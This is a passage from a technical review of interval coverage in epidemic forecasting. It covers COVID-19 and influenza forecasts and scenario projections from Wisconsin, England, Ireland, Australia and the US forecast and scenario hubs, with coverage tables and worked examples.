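Forecast intervals from a system in Wisconsin appeared even more conservative. Aravamuthan, Mandujano Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time estimation and forecasting of COVID-19 cases and hospitalizations*, forecast cases in seven healthcare regions during the surge of autumn 2020. They used EpiNow2, an open-source package that combines a renewal model with reporting delays and fits it by MCMC. Their 90% intervals contained 98.6% of cases over a seven-day horizon.

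However, the researchers calculated this figure by refitting the model with data from 14 days later and checking whether the new median estimates, rather than reported cases, fell inside the earlier intervals. This comparison could not reveal an error shared by both fits, such as a wrong generation interval. A median also varies less than the daily counts. If reporting noise accounts for half the variance of a correct forecast, the forecast's 90% interval for the count will contain the expected count 98% of the time. If Wisconsin's intervals included such noise, as the model's equation for reported cases does, the noise could explain most of the excess.

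The model included uncertainty about R and the reporting delay, but calculated new infections from earlier ones without random variation. It also held R constant over the forecast. Before fitting, the team scaled the case counts to correct for under-testing, then treated the adjusted counts as data.

For hospital admissions, the team used a separate regression model with no transmission in it, and scored its forecasts against the observed numbers:

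| Horizon | Coverage of 20% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 63.1% | 76.2% | 90.5% |
| Three days | 57.5% | 70.2% | 84.5% |
| Seven days | 56.3% | 68.9% | 84.7% |

At seven days, the 20% intervals contained almost three times as many outcomes as they should have, while the 90% intervals contained too few. The forecast distribution put too little probability both near the centre and in the tails, so widening or narrowing all the intervals together would not have corrected both errors.

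### Forecasts from contact surveys in England

During the pandemic, a weekly survey called CoMix asked people in the UK whom they had met. In *Evaluating the use of social contact data to produce age-specific short-term forecasts*, Munday, Abbott and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answers could improve forecasts for seven age groups. They made the forecasts retrospectively, cutting off the final data at each of 29 dates between October 2020 and November 2021, so none of the forecasts used incomplete counts.

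In this renewal model, each age group infects the others. The number of infections from one group to another depends on how often the two groups meet, how infectious the first is and how susceptible the second is. The researchers fitted the model to the previous eight weeks of data, allowing for uncertainty in all of these quantities, the generation interval and the protection from antibodies. For the forecasts, they assumed contacts would stay as they were in the latest survey. The renewal equation did not include randomness in individual infections, and the prior for unexplained variation was tight, centred on 5% of infections.

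They compared the CoMix model with three others that used a 2008 survey, no contact data or no mixing between age groups. The CoMix model's one-week forecasts of infections were the best calibrated, but their 90% intervals still contained fewer than 75% of the values. Coverage typically fell at longer horizons. The forecast target was average infections estimated from a household survey, which are smoother than case counts. A smooth target probably raised coverage in Wisconsin, but here it did not make up for the narrow intervals.

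Coverage depended heavily on the period. From Christmas 2020 through the third lockdown, when contact patterns hardly changed, the CoMix model's 90% intervals contained more than 80% of infection values at all horizons. During the second lockdown, in November 2020, the 90% intervals of two of the other models contained none of the values. Only about two of the fortnightly forecast dates fell in that lockdown, so a few errors that affected every age group may explain the zero coverage.

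Assuming constant contacts becomes less accurate as the forecast horizon lengthens. With a five-day generation interval, a 10% error in the contact rate changes infections by about 14% after one week and 70% after four. The contact data still improved infection forecasts. At four weeks, the CoMix model's continuous ranked probability score was 43% lower than that of the model without mixing between age groups. The CoMix model did not do better for reported cases, where repeating the latest count gave the best four-week forecasts.

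### Four age groups in Ireland

*Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (Temfack and Wyse, 2026) combines age groups with the particle methods described earlier. Each of the four age groups has its own time-varying susceptibility, and a fixed contact matrix links the groups. Infections follow a Poisson distribution, and reported cases follow a negative binomial distribution.

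In an ordinary particle filter, a simulation that fits three age groups well and one badly can get a very low weight, so the filter may discard the good parts with the bad. Temfack and Wyse resample each age group separately, which avoids this but only approximates the dependence between groups. They estimate the reporting noise, the share of infections reported in each group and how fast susceptibility changes. Their model therefore includes more parameter uncertainty than the New Zealand model, but they still fix the generation interval and delays.

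Their test is retrospective and consists of one 14-day forecast, starting on 17 July 2022:

| Age group | Days inside the 95% interval | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–24 | 12 of 14 | 85.7% |
| 25–44 | 13 of 14 | 92.9% |
| 45–64 | 11 of 14 | 78.6% |
| 65 and over | 11 of 14 | 78.6% |

A single extra miss changes coverage by 7 percentage points, and one overestimate of transmission can cause misses on many days and in several groups. Temfack and Wyse suspect that the forecast overestimated transmission in this way. It held susceptibility constant when susceptibility was still falling from a peak in June, and observed cases tended to be below the forecast median.

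Letting susceptibility keep changing would instead have made the intervals too wide to be of much use to a hospital, although they would probably have contained every count. The model's random walk applies to the trend in susceptibility, so a falling susceptibility tends to keep falling, and small random changes in the trend build up quickly. With the prior's median setting of about 0.02 a day, the 95% range for susceptibility after 14 days would run from less than a third of the projected value to 3.5 times that value.

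### Reporting delays in Australian influenza forecasts

All these problems get worse if the forecast starts from the wrong number of cases. In *Anatomy of a seasonal influenza epidemic forecast*, Moss, Zarebski and colleagues produced live weekly forecasts for Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane, the Gold Coast and Toowoomba in 2016 and 2017. They fitted an SEIR model to laboratory-confirmed cases with a particle filter. They used earlier seasons to fix the probability that an infection would become a confirmed case, and also fixed the dispersion of the counts.

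To allow for late reports, the team assumed that the new count could rise by as much as the previous week's count had risen since the last forecast. In Sydney, officials had recorded 838 cases for the week ending 31 July 2016 when the team made its forecast. Based on the previous week's increase, the forecast treated every total from 838 to 1,238 as possible, and the final count was 1,191.

The upper bound differed from the final count by 5% to 13% on average in every city except Melbourne, where longer delays raised the error to 31% in 2016 and 34% in 2017. Melbourne's forecasts of when the epidemic would peak were also less accurate. Late reports increase from week to week while an epidemic grows and decrease after its peak, which predictably weakens the method. Including totals as low as the first count also lowered the forecasts. In the Sydney example, the median was below most of the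 later counts.

Coverage can also depend on the distribution used for late reports and on how much past data the model uses. Greene, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking*, retrospectively assessed New York City's estimates of cases diagnosed but not yet reported. The 95% intervals had higher coverage when the model used a negative binomial distribution rather than a Poisson, and a two-week window of past data rather than a three-week one.

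The Australian forecasts had a more serious problem in 2017, when the epidemic grew larger than the prior allowed. The team had narrowed the prior to epidemics resembling those of past seasons, which made early forecasts of the peak's timing more precise and more accurate. Because the model assumed a fixed probability of confirmation, it treated the extra cases as extra infections, and its susceptible population ran out too soon. Two to five weeks before the peaks, the team multiplied the probability by four. This greatly improved the forecasts of timing, but the factor came from expert judgement, and Moss and colleagues had no strong evidence against three or five. A forecast that treated the probability as uncertain from the start would have been less precise but could have included such a season.

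### The real-time model for England

Public Health England and the University of Cambridge had to change the model they ran together repeatedly during COVID-19. *Real-time nowcasting and forecasting of COVID-19 dynamics in England* (2021), by Birrell, Blake and colleagues, describes the model's use in the first wave. Transmission is deterministic, with eight age groups in each of seven regions. They fitted the model to deaths and antibody surveys, and used mobility data to update contact rates. MCMC accounts for parameter uncertainty, and a negative binomial distribution represents noise in the death counts.

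On 10 May 2020, the model estimated an R of 0.40 in London (95% interval 0.36 to 0.43) and 24 new infections a day (10 to 53). It left out chance in transmission, which matters at such low numbers. The team saw that the model's estimates were too precise and revised it to let transmission vary more. The revised model's estimates for London on 3 June were an R of 0.95 (0.72 to 1.20) and 1,310 infections a day (247 to 4,670).

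Both infection intervals could be right only if daily infections increased at least 4.7-fold in 24 days, yet the central estimate of R was below 1 on both dates. More likely, the first interval was far too narrow. The main text shows three-week forecasts of deaths but does not report their coverage, so this inconsistency is only indirect evidence about the forecasts.

Later versions of the model estimated more quantities instead of fixing them. Birrell, Blake and colleagues (2024) explain in *Real-time modelling of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic in England 2020-2023* that deaths became so rare in the summer of 2020 that they carried little information. The team added data from a household infection survey and hospital admissions, but avoided case counts because changes in testing distorted them. They also let the risk of death per infection, previously constant, change roughly every 100 days.

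### Why coverage runs too high or too low

The same allowance for changing transmission can be too large in one season and too small in another. In an invented example, reporting noise has a standard deviation of 20%, the forecaster's estimate of today's R has a standard deviation of 5%, and R either stays constant or drifts by about 5% per generation. The table uses a normal approximation on the logarithmic scale to show the coverage of 95% intervals when the forecaster makes the wrong assumption about whether R drifts.

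| Generations ahead | Forecast holds R constant, but R drifts | Forecast lets R drift, but R stays constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 4 | 84% | 99% |
| 8 | 70% | Over 99.9% |

The mistake makes little difference to forecasts one generation ahead. By the eighth generation, the first forecaster's intervals miss the outcome six times as often as intended, while the second's almost never miss.

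The English and Irish forecasts resemble the first column, since both held transmission or its main drivers constant while conditions were changing. New Zealand's forecasts resemble the second column, since their model let R vary and the season's peaks were gradual. Wisconsin's model held R constant, but only for a week, which left little time for errors to grow.

The Ebola forecasts do not fit this pattern. They held transmission constant, but their intervals were still too wide because the estimate of current transmission was so uncertain. A flexible model fitted to a short series of noisy counts can have very wide intervals before the forecast begins. In England in May 2020, by contrast, a rigid model made the current state look far more certain than it was.

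Calm conditions also limit what New Zealand's results can show. The model's prior 95% range for R is 0.82 to 1.22, which suits an ordinary winter but would almost rule out the values expected under a lockdown or a much more transmissible variant. The evaluation also left out a harder part of the 2025 season. Its last forecast started on 14 September, but a new influenza subclade kept activity unusually high into November and December.

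## Real-time forecasts from many models

A team that works alone has no other forecasts to compare with its own, so it may not notice that its intervals are too narrow. A forecast hub collects many teams' forecasts of the same counts, combines them into an ensemble and later scores them all. Hubs have the largest record of real-time epidemic forecasts. Those forecasts failed severely for COVID-19 cases, did much better for COVID-19 deaths, and have clearly improved for influenza since 2022–23.

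### How a forecast hub works

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. They wanted a standard set of short-term forecasts that anyone could compare and combine, as *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* explains. A weekly round works like this:

1. The hub sets common targets, such as reported deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead, and names the data source that will settle each outcome.
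2. Before a deadline, each team submits its predictive distribution as a list of quantiles (counts at fixed probability levels), 7 for cases and 23 for deaths.
3. The hub combines the submissions. Its case ensemble was an equally weighted quantile median, like FluSight's.
4. Once officials have published the counts, evaluators score every model and the ensemble against a simple baseline. The baseline carries the latest count forward and bases its intervals on past weekly changes.

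Influenza forecasts now use the same format. In CDC's FluSight challenge for 2024–25, teams forecast hospital admissions in 53 places for the current week and each of the next three. Each forecast had 23 quantiles, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, so a full weekly submission contained 4,876 numbers.

The submission deadline removes most of the advantages that forecasters have in retrospective tests. But teams join late, skip weeks and change their models during the season, so two entries' average scores may cover different periods.

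Most entries are not fully Bayesian. They include neural networks, regressions, random walks and compartmental models tuned by optimisation. The hub's ensemble is not Bayesian either, since its weights are not posterior probabilities and taking medians removes much of the disagreement between models. The hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most models assumed that both would follow a particular course.

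### Nearly ten million case forecasts

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al.) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of US cases, dating from late July 2020 to December 2021, with horizons of one to four weeks. These forecasts provide far less evidence than their number suggests, because about 97% are for counties and the whole set covers only three large national surges, the last incomplete.

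LNQ-ens1 was the only set of forecasts whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at each of the national, state and county levels. Coverage of the 95% intervals in other sets was as low as 23%. No set's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any level. If forecast errors were normally distributed, 50% intervals with 36% coverage would need to be about 44% wider to contain half of outcomes. A later section covers widening intervals in this way.

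LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models using weights its team chose by hand each week. Its forecasts ended in June 2021, before the Delta variant's surge, so its good coverage was not tested against Delta or Omicron. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the ensemble's success came from a particular model, the data or the hand-picked weights.

Only 11 models had a better weighted interval score than the baseline for the country as a whole, and only seven did for states. Most models did even worse in small counties. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to chance playing a larger role in transmission there, and suggest that local models may need to include this randomness explicitly.

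Coverage also depended on the horizon. In 2021, Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, including the hub's leaders, published figures for its state forecasts. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained between 89% and 92% of outcomes for cases, hospital admissions and deaths one week ahead, but coverage for cases was below 80% three and four weeks ahead.

### Growth phases and turning points

Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number (R) to classify each week in each place as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir (the low point between waves). For nearly every model, coverage was highest at the nadir. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of 95% intervals dropped below 50%. In November 2020, the ensemble's coverage fell that low even for forecasts one week ahead.

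Teams generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. Forecasts of an increase were most common at the peak, when cases were about to stop rising. The ensemble often gave a rise or fall a substantial probability but predicted a slower change than occurred.

A small error in R can cause such misses. Suppose cases have been flat, the generation interval is five days, and a forecaster's interval allows for R up to 1.15. If R jumps to 1.3, cases will rise 44% in one week, while the forecaster has allowed for a 22% rise. After four weeks, cases will be 4.3 times the current count, while the forecaster's upper limit is 2.2 times. Reporting noise might make the interval wide enough to include the one-week count, but probably not the four-week count.

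Few models could anticipate a jump in cases. Only three of the 26 assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Forecasters also had no established earlier signal to use, because cases are themselves one of the earliest signs of a change in transmission. The baseline always predicted a flat trend, but it outscored most models while cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wider.

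Judging forecasts only by weeks chosen because cases rose unusually fast can be unfair, since even well-calibrated intervals will miss more often in those weeks and a model that always predicts a surge will look good. But if a quarter of all weeks are growth weeks, and every miss of a calibrated 95% interval falls in one of them, long-run coverage in growth weeks is still 80%. Coverage below 50% in several separate waves is therefore strong evidence that the intervals were too narrow. Reich and colleagues reached the same conclusion because the failures lasted for several consecutive weeks.

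The hub's leaders responded by shortening the forecasts. Their informal rule was to publish a forecast only if its 95% intervals had never contained fewer than half the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. On 6 September 2021 they limited the official case ensemble to two weeks ahead, and by 27 September to one week. They also withdrew forecasts of hospital admissions more than 14 days ahead. CDC, which had its own criteria, stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 because coverage had repeatedly been low during surges.

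### Deaths follow cases

The same hub's forecasts of deaths were much more reliable. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) covers 28 models over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. Across the 50 states and horizons of one to four weeks, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 53%. Its weighted interval score was 39% lower than the baseline's. Coverage fell only slightly at longer horizons, and Reich and colleagues reported that it was 88% four weeks ahead.

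Deaths are easier to forecast because most of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already ill. Suppose for simplicity that 1% of reported cases die, always three weeks after the report. If officials recorded 50,000, 60,000 and 72,000 cases in the last three weeks, they should expect 500, 600 and 720 deaths in the next three. Only the fourth week's deaths depend on cases that nobody has reported yet. Real delays vary, and the share of cases who die changes with testing, treatment and immunity, but 24 of the 28 entries still used case data in some form. The same delay makes deaths a less useful warning, because they rise after hospitals have filled.

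Death forecasts were still less reliable when trends changed. In four waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota in late 2020 and Florida in summer 2021. The intervals contained at least 95% in Louisiana in summer 2020 and Michigan in spring 2021, but only because they were very wide.

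### Bayesian entries in the death forecasts

*A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) lists early entries, a few of which used Bayesian inference. One used it to find the most likely parameter values, which does not by itself carry parameter uncertainty into the forecast. Two others, MechBayes and DDS-NBDS, were more thoroughly Bayesian. MechBayes fitted a compartmental model to cases and deaths, and DDS-NBDS modelled daily cases and deaths jointly without assuming a fixed form for their trend. The table compares their forecasts of deaths by weighted interval score, with the baseline's score set to 1.

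| Entry | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative weighted interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
| DDS-NBDS | 43% | 86% | 1.25 |
| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Median of the 28 entries | 41% | 79% | 0.89 |

MechBayes's 95% intervals had coverage closer to 95% than any other entry's. *Real-Time Mechanistic Bayesian Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Gibson, Reich and Sheldon, 2020) describes the model, which used MCMC to estimate the joint posterior of the parameters and the epidemic's hidden state for each US state. In the fit to past data, the transmission rate could drift by about 20% a day, and the share of infections detected by testing could also drift. The model included negative binomial reporting noise for both cases and deaths.

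The forecast left out chance in transmission, which it modelled with deterministic differential equations, and future changes in the transmission rate, which it held at its average over the last ten days. Large reporting noise may have made up for some of this. At the centre of the prior for that noise, a week's reported deaths in a large state would have a standard deviation of about 21% of the expected number, even if that number were known exactly. Gibson and colleagues estimated the noise from the data, so the actual figure varied. The delay between cases and deaths also reduced the effect of these omissions, since a change in transmission would take weeks to affect deaths.

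Two Bayesian models in a forecast hub for Germany and Poland made the same kind of assumption about future transmission. One of them, a renewal model described in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, held R constant beyond the forecast date, which continued the latest exponential trend. In November 2020, the model's team changed the point from which R was held constant because its estimates had been unstable.

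These entries are too few to show whether Bayesian forecasts are better calibrated in general. MechBayes and DDS-NBDS differed in their models and in how they handled uncertainty, and only one scored better than the baseline. Later evaluations rarely separate Bayesian models from the rest, so they don't answer the question either. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, for example, counted a model as having artificial intelligence or machine learning components if its description included the word "Bayesian".

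### US influenza from 2022 to 2025

The FluSight ensemble's coverage was very low during the steep rise of autumn 2022, but its one-week-ahead 95% intervals still covered at least 90% of outcomes in 65% of that season's weeks, compared with 56% of weeks in the milder season before. The low coverage was therefore concentrated in a short period. Mathis and colleagues found only one model whose coverage stayed above 80% from October 2022 to January 2023, an entry labelled as human judgement that had submitted too few forecasts for the full evaluation.

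Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, followed the ensemble through the next two seasons and tested whether weights could improve it. The official ensemble is untrained, meaning that every model counts equally. A trained ensemble gives model m a weight based on its recent performance:

wₘ = exp(−θ × sₘ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ × sⱼ)

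Here sₘ is the model's weighted interval score relative to the baseline over the previous two, four or six weeks. If θ is 0, all models get equal weight. A model with a relative score of 0.8 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with a score of 1 if θ is 2, and about 7.4 times if θ is 10. The researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the same recent weeks and capped each model's weight at 30%. They then calculated either a weighted median or a weighted mean at each probability level, which, with the three window lengths, made six trained ensembles.

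The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for states and territories, averaged over four weekly horizons.

| Season | Baseline | Untrained median | Six trained ensembles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022–23 | 68% | 81% | 82% to 88% |
| 2023–24 | 86% | 92% | 94% to 96% |
| 2024–25 | 78% | 91% | 93% to 95% |

National coverage for the untrained median was similar, at 81%, 91% and 92%.

Training improved state-level interval coverage in every season, but no version was reliably best. The trained median with a six-week window had the best national score in 2023–24 but was worse than the untrained median in 2024–25, when admissions changed quickly and had several peaks. In 2022–23, the trained means had national scores 2.3 to 3.6 times as high as the untrained median (higher is worse), probably because one extreme forecast can shift a mean much more than a median. Frutos and colleagues conclude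 that the untrained median may be the better choice until one method performs best consistently.

The national comparison has little power to identify the best method. Judging from the percentages for 2022–23, it included only 52 forecasts that season, so the untrained median's 80.8% coverage and the 78.8% of some trained ones differ by a single forecast. Training also needed up to six weeks of earlier forecasts, and influenza peaked early that season, so the comparison missed most of the rise.

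Turning points remained hard to forecast even in the better seasons. In 2023–24, nine models, including the ensemble, had coverage above 90% for the season, but coverage was lowest in the week ending 30 December, when admissions peaked. The ensemble's national 50% intervals also missed the increase in November and the decline in January. In 2024–25, most individual models' 95% intervals were still too narrow, according to the *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. CDC, in the live forecast *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025), warned that ensembles "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends".

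Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, compared ten seasons and found that the ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, while no type of model was consistently best. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate.

European results are similar. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers a hub that forecasts respiratory illness in 26 countries. Over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, the hub's ensemble beat the baseline in most countries, and its intervals were broadly reliable but tended to be somewhat too narrow.

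### England in winter 2024–25

The UK Health Security Agency runs several models itself instead of collecting entries from other teams. Each week in winter 2024–25, it forecast daily hospital admissions for COVID-19 and influenza over the next 14 days. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, report that its 90% intervals often contained close to 90% of outcomes, nationally and locally, and that its 50% intervals often contained more than half.

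All the models were statistical and did not represent infection or immunity. Some extended a smooth curve or a random walk, and others projected the growth rate, in one case from the same weeks of earlier winters. The agency combined the models in a linear pool, mixing their simulated outcomes in equal shares. This preserved the disagreement between models, which taking a median would have reduced.

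Average coverage again hid a difficult period. Influenza intervals usually contained more outcomes than they should have, but coverage dropped in mid-November, when admissions began rising earlier than expected. The peak came in late December, during a planned two-week break in forecasting, so the published record leaves out the weeks when the forecasts would probably have done worst. Kennedy and colleagues later ran the models for those weeks, and the models performed poorly.

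The agency also forecast whether admissions would rise by at least 20%, fall by at least 20% or change by less than that over two weeks. Nationally, the outcome it rated most likely was correct 63% of the time for influenza and 56% for COVID-19. For local health areas, it was correct 51% and 35% of the time. Random guessing would be correct about a third of the time. Intervals can therefore have good coverage even when forecasts often get the epidemic's direction wrong.

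### Why recent winters went better

The choice of target explains part of the difference. In 2020 and 2021, the US hub forecast cases and deaths during the same waves, and its four-week-ahead intervals were clearly more reliable for deaths. But the target cannot explain why influenza coverage rose from 81% in 2022–23 to 92% in 2023–24, because FluSight forecast hospital admissions in both seasons. Admissions can also be hard to forecast, and the COVID-19 hub had to withdraw its longer-range forecasts of them.

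FluSight used the same untrained median throughout, so a better method of combining models cannot explain that rise either. The trained ensembles would have added a few percentage points, but they were not the official forecast. But the individual models may have improved. Hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until February 2022, so teams had very little data in the first seasons and more each year.

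The baseline gives a rough measure of how difficult each season was, because it uses only past weekly changes and not the usual shape of a winter. By this measure, 2023–24 was the easiest of the three. The ensemble's intervals missed 58% as many outcomes as the baseline's in 2022–23 and 57% as many in 2023–24, so the ensemble's improvement in 2023–24 could be due entirely to an easier season.

CDC's *Influenza Activity in the United States during the 2024–25 Season* classes the season as high severity. The baseline missed 22% of outcomes that season, up from 14% the year before, while the ensemble missed only 9%, or 39% as many as the baseline. This suggests that the models had improved and that mild conditions were not the whole explanation. However, this is only one season, and the baseline's intervals also change as it accumulates past data.

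These figures cannot show whether the models improved because of better methods or because teams had more seasons to learn from. Forecasts seem to do better when influenza rises at a familiar time. Coverage fell in the US in autumn 2022 and in England in November 2024, when influenza rose earlier than usual. But admissions were also growing quickly in both cases, and that alone could have caused the drop in coverage.

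England's results are harder to compare with the pandemic forecasts because the horizon was two weeks instead of four, the target was admissions, the agency pooled its models differently, and COVID-19 admissions stayed nearly flat. Any of these differences could have improved coverage. The COVID-19 forecasts do show that good coverage is possible for that disease when admissions change little.

Intervals can fail without a new variant or a sudden change in behaviour. The COVID-19 ensemble's coverage fell below 50% in November 2020, before Alpha, Delta or Omicron had spread widely in the United States, and the influenza ensemble failed in 2022 without a new pathogen. All these failures occurred during rapid growth. How much a new variant would worsen such failures in today's ensembles is unknown, because no winter from 2022–23 to 2024–25 brought a shock comparable to the arrival of Omicron.

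## Projections months ahead under stated assumptions

Forecast hubs predict about four weeks ahead, but some decisions depend on what will happen months later. Officials who decide in summer whom to offer an autumn booster want to know what the winter will be like with and without it. Modellers answer such questions with projections based on stated assumptions about vaccination, behaviour or new variants.

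In the largest evaluation of epidemic projections so far, 95% intervals contained just under 80% of outcomes, even after the researchers excluded the weeks in which an unexpected variant had invalidated the assumptions.

### What a projection interval leaves out

A projection gives the probabilities of future counts y under one scenario s. A forecast has to average over every scenario that might occur:

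p(y | D) = Σₛ P(s | D) × p(y | D, s)

Here P(s | D) is the probability of the scenario given today's data. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, point out that projections usually supply the second factor but not P(s | D).

Suppose a modeller projects weekly hospital admissions three months ahead. Assuming no new variant, the projection is a normal distribution with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 150, so its 95% interval runs from about 710 to 1,290. Assuming a new variant, the mean is 3,000 and the standard deviation 600. Suppose also that each projection is exactly right if its assumption holds.

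| Probability of a new variant | 95% interval of the combined forecast | Coverage of the no-variant interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 710 to 1,380 | 93% |
| 5% | 710 to 3,000 | 90% |
| 20% | 720 to 3,690 | 76% |
| 50% | 750 to 3,990 | 48% |

The 95% interval that assumes no new variant is conditionally calibrated, meaning that it contains 95% of outcomes when no such variant emerges. Its coverage over all possible futures is lower and depends on the probability that one emerges, which the projection does not give.

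Runge and colleagues set two conditions for turning a set of scenarios into a forecast. Together, the scenarios must represent the full uncertainty about the most important parameters, and each one needs a probability, which the forecaster can update by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The second condition is hard to meet because nobody can estimate the chance of a new variant precisely enough. In the example, raising that chance from 2% to 5% more than doubles the upper limit.

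Many scenarios are also unsuitable for averaging because modellers include them only for comparison. In December 2020, one set of US projections included a scenario without COVID-19 vaccination, although regulators had already approved a vaccine. Modellers could use it to show how much vaccination would help, but its probability was practically zero.

A simpler approach is to show how much the result depends on an assumption. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* does this by comparing a four-week projection in which nothing changes with simulations in which the transmission rate is 25% higher or 25% lower. If the reproduction number (R) is currently 1 and the generation interval is five days, the higher rate multiplies daily infections by about 3.5 in four weeks, and the lower rate cuts them by 80%. This range is not a prediction interval, because the three rates are not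 assigned probabilities.

### Wrong assumptions or a wrong model

A projection can miss because the scenario or the model was wrong. Suppose a team assumes that 80% of older people will take a booster and projects 1,000 hospital admissions, with an interval of 700 to 1,300. Only 60% take it, and 1,800 people are admitted. The team can rerun the same model with the true uptake. If it gives 1,700, with an interval of 1,400 to 2,000, the wrong assumption explains the miss. If it gives 1,100, with an interval of 800 to 1,400, the error is in the model. The two errors can also cancel, so an accurate projection doesn't prove that either the scenario or the model was right.

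Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, suggest that reruns of this kind might be a better test of the models. They evaluate the original projections instead, and try to separate the two kinds of error by selecting the scenarios and weeks in which the assumptions were closest to reality.

### Four scenarios in every round

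The Scenario Modeling Hub began in December 2020 as a longer-range counterpart to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it ran 16 rounds of projections and published 14, leaving out a practice round and one that Omicron made obsolete before its release. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the states and the whole country, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Most of the models were compartmental.

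Almost every round had a two-by-two design, in which the organisers chose two factors and set a low and a high value for each. Round 12, in January 2022, was about Omicron. The first factor was immune escape, which raised the risk of infection for people with prior immunity by either 50% or 80%. The second was severity, with the risk of hospital admission and death either 30% or 70% below Delta's. Each team submitted 23 quantiles for every count under each of the four resulting scenarios.

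The organisers usually wanted the true value of a factor to fall between the two values assumed in the scenarios. Howerton and colleagues could check this for 19 of the 28 factors in the published rounds, and found that it did for 14. These included all eight factors that concerned a variant's properties or waning immunity, but only six of the eleven that concerned vaccine uptake.

That record probably looks better than a complete one would, because the researchers found no data good enough to check the assumptions about restrictions and people's compliance with them, which are among the hardest things to predict. A wider range is also more likely to bracket what happened, so bracketing is weak evidence that the scenarios were informative.

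### Which weeks count

To test the models, Howerton and colleagues kept only what they call plausible scenario-weeks. They selected these in two steps:

1. They dropped the rest of a round once a variant that its scenarios had not anticipated made up more than half of infections nationally. This removed 79 of 400 projected weeks.
2. Within each round, they kept the scenario whose assumptions came closest to the actual vaccination figures and later estimates of the variant's properties. When the data could not separate two scenarios, they kept both and weighted them equally.

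A further 29 weeks were excluded because they fell after March 2023, when a main source of case and death counts stopped. That left 292 weeks, of which 173 had two plausible scenarios. All the coverage figures below for the hub's ensemble and individual models refer to these 292 weeks.

Howerton and colleagues report that unanticipated variants arrived an average of 22 weeks into the projections, with a median of 16. The average may overstate how long a scenario lasts when a surprise variant interrupts it. For five of the interrupted rounds, they list 13, 22, 16, 13 and 13 usable weeks, an average of about 15, so the 22-week average probably also includes rounds that no surprise variant cut short. Users had even less time, because the projections were published an average of five weeks after the scenarios were finalized.

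### The trimmed pool and its coverage

The hub combined its models in a linear pool, which keeps their disagreement. But from the fourth round, it trimmed the pool by discarding the highest and lowest of the models' cumulative probabilities at each possible count and averaging the rest.

Suppose five models give probabilities of 60%, 97%, 99%, 100% and 100% that admissions will stay below 20,000. The ordinary pool averages all five and leaves a 9% chance of exceeding 20,000. The trimmed pool drops the 60% and one of the 100%s, which lowers that chance to 1.3%. Trimming therefore limits the influence of a single extreme model, even when that model is right about a coming surge. In a round with four teams, it discards half the values at every point.

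The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals across all locations and published rounds.

| Weekly count | Trimmed pool | Median single model | Middle half of single models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 31% to 49% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% | 31% to 54% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 31% to 49% |

Pooling clearly helped, but the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 79% of outcomes, so they missed about four times as many as they should have. Howerton and colleagues still call this coverage near the target. If errors were normally distributed, the ensemble's intervals would have to be about 56% wider to reach 95% coverage, and the typical single model's intervals for cases would have to be almost four times as wide as they were.

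Some of the shortfall may come from inaccurate scenario assumptions rather than the models. The researchers judged plausibility only from national figures, but most projections were for states, and teams could decide how vaccine uptake varied between states. A scenario could match national figures and still be far off in Mississippi or Vermont, and the resulting miss would count against the models. The researchers also treated all plausible weeks the same, however closely the assumptions matched events.

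The trimmed pool ranked among the top three entries in 39 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. Depending on the outcome, its weighted interval score was 39% to 58% lower than that of a baseline that held counts at their starting level.

### Delta, Omicron and waning immunity

The overall percentages conceal large differences between rounds:

| Rounds | Main subject | Performance in plausible weeks |
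| --- | --- | --- |
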